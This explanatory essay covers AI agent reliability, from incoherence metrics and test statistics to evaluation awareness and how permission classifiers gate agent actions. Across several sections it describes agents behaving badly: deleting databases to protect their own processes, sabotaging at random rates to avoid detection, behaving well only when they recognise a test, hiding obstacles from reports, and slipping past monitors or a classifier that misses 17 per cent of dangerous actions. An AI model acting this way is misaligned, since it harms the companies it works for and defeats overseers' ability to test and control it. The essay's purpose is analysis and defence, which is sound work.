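According to the study's summary, larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM calls this a selective account of mixed results. By his reading, incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

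He also objects to treating the small trained networks as evidence about misalignment. A small network that stops short of the lowest point makes a consistent error, but it does so because it is unable to reach that point, and nothing suggests that it was heading for a different one. David Johnston defended the experiment in the comments. He thought it gave some evidence that models learn the right target before they become reliable at reaching it, and said the critique did not address that result.

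Johnston is right that the result is relevant, but the networks learned from examples that all led to the correct destination. Such an experiment can show how quickly a network learns a goal that its training data specify perfectly, but not what happens when training rewards a slightly different goal from the one the developer intended.

Hägele and colleagues also cite a survey in which one group ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent entities were ranked as less coherent. The survey had only 15 participants, including those who drew up the lists, and it mostly records their impression that intelligent things are complicated. A large company may seem less coherent than an ant because it pursues more projects, but it can also do more damage.

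The researchers have a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, a system whose state changes step by step according to a rule. Only a vanishingly small fraction of all such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. RobertM replies in a post that the fraction producing grammatical English is also vanishingly small, yet language models do so easily because developers train them to. Developers also train agents to complete long tasks, which requires keeping to a goal and recovering from mistakes.

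That answer greatly weakens the theoretical argument but does not establish the opposite conclusion. Training for long tasks should reduce errors of every kind, and nobody knows whether consistent or inconsistent errors will shrink faster. The revised blog post describes the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error incoherence as "inconsistent", which fairly describes the evidence.

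### Rare failures can still have a purpose

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that an inconsistent model has no goal. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error comes from variance, and he asks why this should reassure anyone that the model will not coherently pursue its own goals.

Suppose an agent does the same file-tidying job 100 times and succeeds in 99 runs. In the other run, it happens to notice that the customer database holds the administrator's job records, and it deletes the database to protect one of its own processes. Its error incoherence is 99 per cent, the same as if it had failed that run by misreading a folder name.

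The score also doesn't measure how much damage a failure causes. A lost database and a misplaced spreadsheet each count as one failure, even though the 99 successful runs don't make up for losing the database.

A consistent failure, for its part, may have no purpose behind it. RobertM notes that a broken model which gives the same answer to everything is perfectly "coherent" by this measure. Errors can be consistent or inconsistent whether or not the agent has an aim:

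| | Fails on every attempt | Fails on a few attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No unwanted aim | Always takes the folder "orders_old" for stale data | Usually checks the folder first, but occasionally does not |
| Unwanted aim | Deletes the database whenever it holds the job records | Deletes it only in runs where its notes turn to the job records |

Whether a purposeful failure counts as bias or variance depends largely on where its trigger comes from. If the trigger is part of the prompt, such as a file that mentions the administrator's script, it is present in every attempt at that task. If the agent also reacts to it the same way every time, the failure is pure bias. In *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), for example, a long-term goal written into the prompt was the strongest driver of scheming in the five older models tested.

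A trigger may also arise by chance while the model is reasoning. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can follow different lines of thought. If only one of them leads to the idea of deleting the database, the failure counts as variance.

Two agents can have the same aims and the same 1 per cent failure rate but very different error incoherence. Suppose one agent does 100 different jobs, and a trigger in one of them gives it an idea that makes it fail that job every time. Its error incoherence is 0 per cent. If the other agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting the same idea in any job, its error incoherence is 99 per cent. What counts as variance also depends on what changes between attempts. In the GPQA and MMLU experiments, the worked examples in the prompt changed, so the effect of a trigger in one of those examples would have counted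 as variance.

Incoherence also depends on the point from which a task is repeated. In the reruns that began just before Claude Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer, the model attacked every time, even with 16 corrective facts, which is an incoherence of 0 per cent. In the original tests it behaved badly in nine of 43 runs, which would be an incoherence of 79 per cent if all the runs had been repeats of one task. A model that is unlikely to start on a harmful course may still be very unlikely to leave it once it has started.

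Some agents might have a reason to be inconsistent. A commenter on RobertM's post observed that the best strategy in many games is partly random, as when a poker player bluffs unpredictably. An agent that wanted to sabotage its work without getting caught might likewise choose jobs to spoil at random, say one in 100. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model may be able to take an action deliberately at a very low rate under some conditions. Anthropic had not seen it do so without hints on how or an obvious outside source of random numbers.

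### What the measure can still tell a company

Johnston offers the best argument for giving the results some weight. Many people who fear misaligned AI expect its abilities to extend to new situations more readily than its good intentions do. Such a system would be competent but have the wrong objective. It would usually know which action served that objective best, so it would tend to fail in the same way each time. An agent that errs because a situation is new to it has no reason to be so consistent. On this view, finding mostly scattered errors is evidence against competence combined with a wrong objective, though Johnston describes it as "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

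An agent with no stable aim is somewhat more likely to behave inconsistently, so inconsistency is weak evidence that an agent has no such aim. Inconsistency also makes an unwanted aim harder to pursue. If the aim appears in only one run out of 100, the other 99 will not help with it, and later runs may not continue a plan that an earlier one began. But a single run may be enough if the harmful action cannot be undone.

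One of the study's authors conceded in reply to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The researchers have since renamed the measure "error-incoherence" and changed "evidence" to "a piece of evidence" in the blog post, but they did not give up the forecast.

A company can use the distinction by repeating a failed job in an isolated copy of its systems. If the failure happens every time, it has a stable cause, such as a misleading folder name or an unwanted aim. Changing the name or moving the job records would help the company tell which. If the failure does not recur, it is rare from that starting point. The company still needs to examine what the agent was doing in the run that failed, ideally by restarting that run partway through.

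### Goals that training rewards by mistake

Hägele and colleagues qualify their forecast by dividing bias into two parts: the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They expect the first part to shrink towards zero, along with the variance, as models become more capable. The second part need not shrink, because a better learner only becomes better at whatever the training rewards. They worry that this part would come to dominate the error where developers reward the wrong thing.

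They believe their own tasks had no meaningful flaw of this sort. A GPQA question has a correct answer, and a model gains nothing by giving a different one. The experiments therefore offered many chances to observe ordinary mistakes but very few to observe purposeful failures. The safety questions came closer to testing for purposeful failure, but they mainly tested what a model says it would do.

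Commercial training is messier and can reward cheating. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the models that Redwood Research described appeared to have learned to make unfinished work look complete. Anthropic checks its training exercises for loopholes that reward cheating, but acknowledges that it trained Mythos Preview on some faulty exercises before catching them. Hägele and colleagues conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. They expect accidents to outnumber failures caused by goals that models weren't trained to pursue, but purposeful failures could still be common if developers unintentionally train models to pursue the wrong goals.

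When a scenario gives a model something to pursue, its failures can be very consistent. In the laboratory that Lynch and colleagues simulated, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, which gives an error incoherence of 5 per cent. This result shows that a capable 2026 model can fail consistently on a complex job, and that the mix of failures in a set of tests depends on which temptations the tests contain. It doesn't show what most failures will look like, because the scenario was designed to bring out such behaviour.

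The same problem affects any extrapolation to future systems. Overall error has often fallen along a smooth curve as models grew, so researchers have been able to predict the performance of larger models from measurements on small ones. Trends in bias and variance might extend to larger models too, but only for tasks like the ones measured, where somebody can define the right answer in advance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals.

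### Fewer failures but worse ones

Even a correct forecast of the number of failures would not show which kind deserves more attention. In the April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin, and as probably the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but can still put clients in more danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places.

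The comparison shows that the harm from either kind of failure can grow as agents improve, because people trust better agents with more. It does not by itself show which kind is more likely. A guide can slip on a dangerous ridge without meaning any harm, and the incidents that worried Anthropic mostly involved reckless steps towards finishing an assigned task. Anthropic did not believe that the model had significant coherent goals of its own.

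Purposeful harm can also be greater because the agent can choose when to act. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a broadly consistent set of unwanted aims influences most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, in which unwanted behaviour appears only in certain situations. It treats these as two ends of a spectrum and considers the coherent end more dangerous. A model with the same aim everywhere is more likely to have that aim when the best opportunity arises. It could also take many small steps in different conversations that add up to something serious. However, coherent misalignment should be easier to find in testing because it appears in more situations.

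An agent that chooses which jobs to fail can do more damage with fewer failures than one that fails at random. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 jobs in a year. Ten of these would each cost $5 million if they went wrong, and each of the other 9,990 would cost $1,000. If the agents fail at random in one job out of 1,000, they will fail about ten times a year. The average failure costs about $6,000, so the expected loss is about $60,000, and there is about a 99% chance that none of the expensive jobs will fail that year. If wrecking one of the expensive jobs would serve an agent's aim, it needs to fail only once to cost the company $5 million.

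If both happened in the same year, random errors would account for ten of the 11 failures but only about 1 per cent of the loss. That comparison is unfair because the random errors are nearly certain and the aim may not exist. The two expected losses are equal if there is a 1.2 per cent chance that the agent has such an aim and succeeds. If the chance is higher, the company should expect to lose more from deliberate failures than from accidents. These figures are invented, but with real ones the answer would still depend on how much the cost of putting a job right varies. If every job costs about the same to put right, a misaligned agent gains little from being able to choose where it fails.

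Greater capability lowers the rate of random errors on any given job, but it also makes an agent with an unwanted aim better at recognising the jobs where it could do the most harm and at succeeding when it acts. It is unclear whether greater capability makes such an aim more or less likely. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the newer Mythos 5 as slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, so alignment does not improve with every release. By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

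For agents like those of 2026, accidents and recklessness probably cause far more failures than hidden aims do. Whether they also cause most of the expected damage depends on how well a misaligned agent could choose when to act. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in the spring, the model could not reliably pick the best opportunities for a secret task. That inability is a reason to worry less about purposeful harm from Mythos Preview, but a more capable successor may not share it.

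## What a clean test record proves

Before giving an agent permission to delete data, a company can run it on practice jobs and count the failures. If there are none, the clean record limits how high the failure rate on real jobs can be, provided the practice jobs resemble the real ones and the agent treats both the same way.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails each job with probability p, and the outcome of one job does not affect the others. The chance of n jobs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller for any higher p. After 3,000 clean jobs, the company can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. "95 per cent confidence" means that an agent with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20.

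To find the limit for any number of jobs, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean jobs needed | Failures this rate would cause in 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 |
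| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.01 |

A single failure in 3,000 jobs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. The company cannot remove the failure from the record by fixing the fault, because the fix may not have worked or may have introduced a new fault. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time. For the same reason, an agent needs new tests when its developer replaces the underlying model.

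They also calculated that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for some time without failing, the observer should expect a 50 per cent chance that it will run for as long again. By the same formula, an agent that has completed 3,000 jobs without a failure has a chance of 3,000 ÷ 13,000, or about 23 per cent, of completing the next 10,000 without one.

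The problem is much worse for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours. A single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years. Agents are easier to test, because few of them need to be that reliable and a company can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli also noted that someone has to check each result, which often takes longer than running the program. For an agent that reorganises files or writes reports, checking may be the slowest part of the test.

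### Small errors in long jobs

An agent's job may take hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and any error ruins the job, the agent will complete a 500-step job with probability 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. To complete 99 per cent of such jobs, it must fail at no more than about one step in 50,000.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Agents can often repair their mistakes. If this agent repaired nine errors out of ten, it would complete about 95 per cent of the jobs. Errors may also cluster, since an agent that misunderstands its task at step 20 may get the next 200 steps wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more jobs free of errors but puts more errors in each of the others.

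A company should test whole jobs of the length it plans to assign, instead of estimating reliability from tests of single steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends measuring everything the agent does during a task, not only the final result. It also notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, so a record of 3,000 jobs without a catastrophe is very different from a record of 3,000 jobs without any failure.

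### Repeated runs and new tasks

The rule of three requires independent runs, and repeated runs of the same few jobs are not independent. Suppose the company has 30 practice jobs and runs each one 100 times. If all 3,000 runs are clean, the agent probably does not fail at random on those 30 jobs. But it may still fail every time it meets a certain kind of folder that none of those jobs contained. For a consistent fault like this, the sample size is the number of different jobs, so 30 clean jobs show only that such folders probably turn up in fewer than about 10 per cent of jobs.

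In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured how agents respond to repetition and to small changes. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The models attempted every task five times under the same conditions. They also attempted the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools that sometimes broke.

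The researchers scored consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. All the models had fairly low scores, because agents that could solve a task often solved it on some attempts and failed on others. Overall reliability combined consistency, robustness to changes, and how well an agent could judge its own chance of success. It improved much less over the two years than accuracy did, rising moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the others.

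Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", but an agent that handles only one of these requests can pass a company's test of that wording and then fail a customer who uses the other.

With five attempts at each of 26 tasks, these tests have only 130 runs, so even a perfect record would be consistent with a failure rate of about 2 per cent. More capable models have also come out since. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent. They also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and good at judging its own chances while pursuing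 goals its user does not want.

### When use differs from the tests

Even 3,000 different test jobs support a claim about real work only if they resemble that work. Littlewood and Strigini applied this condition to any prediction from testing. They observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

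An agent that succeeds at a hard job may still fail at one that looks easier, because software fails on particular combinations of events. Engineers in other fields can often rely on a safety margin. If a bridge has held 40 tonnes, they can be fairly confident that it will hold 30.

Even ordinary changes can cause trouble for the company's agent. A new employee may phrase requests differently, or an engineer may move a live database into a folder with an old name. Suppose none of the practice jobs involved a misleading folder, but 1 real job in 100 does, and the agent makes a mistake with half of these folders. Its failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, five times the limit that the company worked out from 3,000 clean jobs. The company calculated that limit correctly, but it applies only to jobs like the ones in the practice set.

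### Waymo's crash record and the freeway restriction

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas, so its safety record comes from real use. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, reported by Fortune in November 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is a strong argument for letting the cars drive without a human at the wheel.

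On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them, its second freeway pause of the year. The company says no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

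The crash statistics and the DMV's finding can both be right, because an average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and one in 10,000 of Waymo's miles runs through a construction closure. The record would then include 27,000 miles of closures, where human drivers would have had about 0.1 injury crashes. If Waymo's cars had ten times the human rate of injury crashes there, they would have had about one, and the 82 per cent figure would hardly change. These rates are invented, but they show how a very large record can contain almost no evidence about a rare situation.

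*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing. The restrictions stopped short of a full ban, and a week later the cars were still carrying passengers on city streets. The DMV acted because cars had entered closed lanes, which can reveal a fault before it has caused enough crashes to appear in the injury statistics.

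### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If it had an aim its principal does not want, it would then have a reason to behave well until the test was over. Nobody has suggested that Waymo's cars drive more carefully when their crashes are being counted. A more accurate copy of the company's folders would help only as long as the agent could not tell it from the original.

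Suppose an agent always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of 3,000 clean runs, only the other 300 are evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the job is real. The limit on its failure rate in real jobs then rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent of the runs, the limit is about 10 per cent. The company usually cannot tell which runs the agent recognised, so it does not know which limit applies.

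A pass is also weaker evidence about intent if the agent can recognise the test. Suppose the company puts the probability that its agent has misaligned intent at 5 per cent, and an agent without misaligned intent would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. If an agent with misaligned intent would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability to about 1 per cent. If such an agent recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 4.7 per cent.

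Models have recognised tests since at least 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. The measured rates have not risen steadily since then. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast gives 41.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, when the model reasoned at high effort.

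GPT-6 Astra also had a perfect score on an important test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model would go beyond its permitted target when facing a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Such a large difference could reflect a real improvement, but it could also have arisen because the model recognised the test. Apollo wrote of its own results for the same model that, given the higher rates of awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted in the publication Transformer. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability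 across settings.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and performed similarly on most alignment tests. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later versions to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes its approach. He argues that similar scores are bad news because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow.

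He may be right about the trend, but the system card's finding does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra has an unwanted aim, or even that it behaves better when it recognises a test. An honest shop assistant may also notice that a customer is really an inspector. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it "metagaming", and says that this does not cause harm in itself but is necessary for getting around some safeguards.

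The figures are also hard to compare. A model's written mentions of tests may increase because it recognises more tests or because it more often mentions the ones it recognises. They may decrease because the model has stopped writing such thoughts down. OpenAI gives this last possibility as a reason to study metagaming throughout training.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse in tests than it is in use. An agent that avoids harm only when the consequences are real might behave badly in a test it recognizes and well in real use. It would still be dangerous if it mistook a real system for a simulated one.

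A test that finds a problem is useful even if the model recognises the test. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, even though GPT-6.2 Astra often showed signs of recognising tests. To find out whether awareness changes a model's behaviour, researchers can give it the same job with and without clues that it is a test. If the model behaves the same way in both versions, and its notes show that it noticed the clues, the company has some reason to trust its other test results.

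### Evidence about intent beyond standard tests

According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Evidence from outside standard tests is especially useful for judging intent, because Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict the incidents of 2026.

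A developer can look at what the training rewarded. If a model earned points by fooling an automatic scorer, it had a chance to learn to do so, whatever its later test results. A model may also pass a test because its training included similar exercises, so it matters that OpenAI's revised card specifies which alignment evaluations the company built after training.

A developer's record with earlier models is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For someone with no prior opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight well-behaved models in a row would justify 90 per cent confidence in the ninth, but only if the ninth resembled the others, which it may not if it can do much more than they could.

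Researchers might be able to tell from a model's internal activations that it recognises a test, even when it does not write this down. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes analyses of the model's internals and tests of its ability to evade safeguards. Researchers could also weaken the activations associated with recognising a test and see whether the model behaves worse. If it did, its good behaviour might have depended on knowing about the test, though the intervention might also have damaged something else. Anthropic's attempt to read Mythos 5's beliefs from its activations was inconclusive, so a clean result from such tools should not carry much weight yet.

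More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, which replays past conversations, with privacy protections, and has a new model supply the answers. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that this improved OpenAI's estimates of how models would behave after release and made the models less likely to recognise a test. For coding agents, OpenAI simulates the results of tool calls so that nothing happens on live systems. The method makes tests more representative, but past conversations cannot include the jobs that people will give only to a more capable model. The rule of three also still applies, so OpenAI would need about 3 million clean replays to rule out a behaviour that occurs more than once in a million conversations.

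A company's own records of an agent's use come from exactly the work the company cares about. But they have the same gap as Waymo's miles, because they cover only the situations and permissions the agent has had so far. They also include only the failures that somebody noticed.

A company can combine all this evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that adding one modest piece of evidence to another increases confidence only modestly. The increase is even smaller if a single problem could have made both unreliable. A model that recognises ordinary tests may also recognise a replayed conversation, and its notes may be misleading in both, but the content of its training exercises does not depend on what it recognised. After 3,000 clean tests, a company worried about intent would probably learn more from a detailed account of those exercises than from another 3,000 tests, though usually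 only the developer can supply that account.

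## Deciding which actions to allow

A deployment gate is a check that an agent must pass before its release, or that one of its actions must pass before it is carried out. Backups, approval prompts and limits on access can all be part of a gate. Some gates work well against a confused agent but poorly against one with its own aim, so the company with the shared drive needs to know which failures each of its gates can stop.

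### Gates for mistakes and gates for intent

In the earlier example, the company's agents delete live data by mistake about twice a year. If staff can restore the data from a backup for $2,000 each time, the mistakes will cost about $4,000 a year. Without a backup, each mistake would cost $100,000, for a total of about $200,000 a year. The agents' error rate is the same in both cases, but whether the permission is worth granting may depend on the backup.

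Other safeguards against mistakes make them less frequent or less damaging. An agent with access to one folder cannot damage the rest of the drive by misreading a name, and an engineer who approves each large deletion may remember that "orders_old" is still in use despite its name. The company can relax these safeguards as the agent's error rate falls.

It cannot relax gates for intent on the same grounds, because an agent with an unwanted aim may do its assigned work perfectly until it gets an opportunity. These gates have to limit what the agent can reach, however often it succeeds. Many measures serve both purposes but need a stricter design to work against intent:

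| Measure | Against a mistake | Against misaligned intent |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | Enough if one error is unlikely to hit both copies | Must lie beyond the agent's permissions |
| Holding folder for deleted files | Helps even if the agent may empty it later | Helps only if somebody else empties it |
| Approval of costly steps | The approver must know the systems | The approver must also check the agent's account of the step |
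| Permission that ends with the job | Limits how much one error can damage | Also shortens the time in which an opportunity can arise |
| No access to logs or to the agent's own permissions | Makes little difference, since few jobs lead there | Keeps the other measures in force |

Even the standard for mistakes is easy to miss. At PocketOS, one command removed the live database together with the backups stored beside it.

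Anthropic applied the last kind of limit to Claude Mythos Preview, which worked extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company but had no permission to manage access controls. In its April risk update, the company conceded that the model still had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things the assessment considered, so limited access alone could not rule any of those out. Most of the access an agent needs for useful work also lets it do harm. A company that cannot withhold that access can still check each action before the agent takes it.

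### How auto mode sorts actions

By default, Claude Code asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with three tiers of permission, which Anthropic based on how much damage an action could do.

The first tier consists of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any specific actions the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends user rules that are broad enough to permit almost any command. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder. These go ahead without a check because programmers keep a history of such files and can review or reverse the changes. The third tier covers everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A second AI model, called the classifier, has to approve these.

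The first two tiers make sense mainly as gates for mistakes, since they leave an agent with its own aim free to read.

The classifier's design places less trust in the agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to allow a dangerous step. Anthropic also removes the results of the agent's tools, because these may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the commands let through the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, the classifier sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

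More than 20 default rules describe what to block. They cover irreversible destruction and leaks of data, changes that weaken security or switch off logging, the use of untrusted code or services, and attempts to skip review on shared systems. The classifier compares an action with these rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it.

The classifier decides whether to allow an action in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and proceed immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the classifier examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may then allow the action.

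When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer way to do the job without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session. This limit is useful whether the blocked actions come from incompetence or misaligned intent, because a gate that misses some dangerous actions is more likely to let one through the more often an agent tries.

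### Nine misses out of 52

Anthropic measured the classifier's false positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
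| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted that trade-off because it wanted agents to work for long periods without interruption. A company protecting a payments system might prefer to use the first stage alone, even though it wrongly blocks one harmless action in 12.

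The 0.4 per cent rate of wrong blocks is more reliable than the 17 per cent rate of misses. The first rests on about 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 actions, which is enough to estimate it closely. The second rests on nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

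In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. Changing the classifier's instructions created drawbacks that outweighed any improvement. A company using the agent can reduce the problem by stating exactly what the agent may delete or change, which leaves the classifier less to infer.

The rarity of dangerous actions also makes most alarms false, even when the false positive rate is very low. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year, of which 100 are dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would stop 83 of the dangerous actions and about 4,000 harmless ones, so about one block in 50 would be correct. A person who had to review every block would soon expect each one to be a false alarm. Auto mode avoids this by sending the block back to the agent, which usually finds another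 way to do the job.

The number of blocks is a poor measure of how much harm a gate prevents. In August, Anthropic reported that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one block, and took this as evidence that auto mode was useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10 per cent chance of at least one wrong block.

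Individual cases are better evidence that the gate is useful. In one session at Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent from shutting down processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software. The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs occupying hundreds of processors. Auto mode also blocked another agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records but tried to use a role with full administrative control.

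All of this concerns agents that were trying to do what the user asked. The closest thing to a test against misaligned intent came from Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. The miss rate across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate in ordinary use. It is also an unreliable estimate for a misaligned agent, because Apollo's attacks did not come from an agent choosing when to attack.

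### People who approve almost everything

Whether a miss rate of 17 per cent is acceptable depends on the alternative, which for most companies is asking a person. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. The company suspects approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them. A high approval rate does not prove this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

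A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

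Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused just six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers, who approved commands habitually, would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers had less to lose than people working on their own systems, which may have made them careless. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did well in it. Even so, none of this is likely to reverse such a wide gap, and the drop over a session is what fatigue would produce.

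The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work they were doing, and an AI model did the grading. The figures also don't measure how common such harm is in unflagged sessions.

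A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had already either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. Users tend to switch off checks that interrupt them too often, and the protection they lose is one of the drawbacks of such checks.

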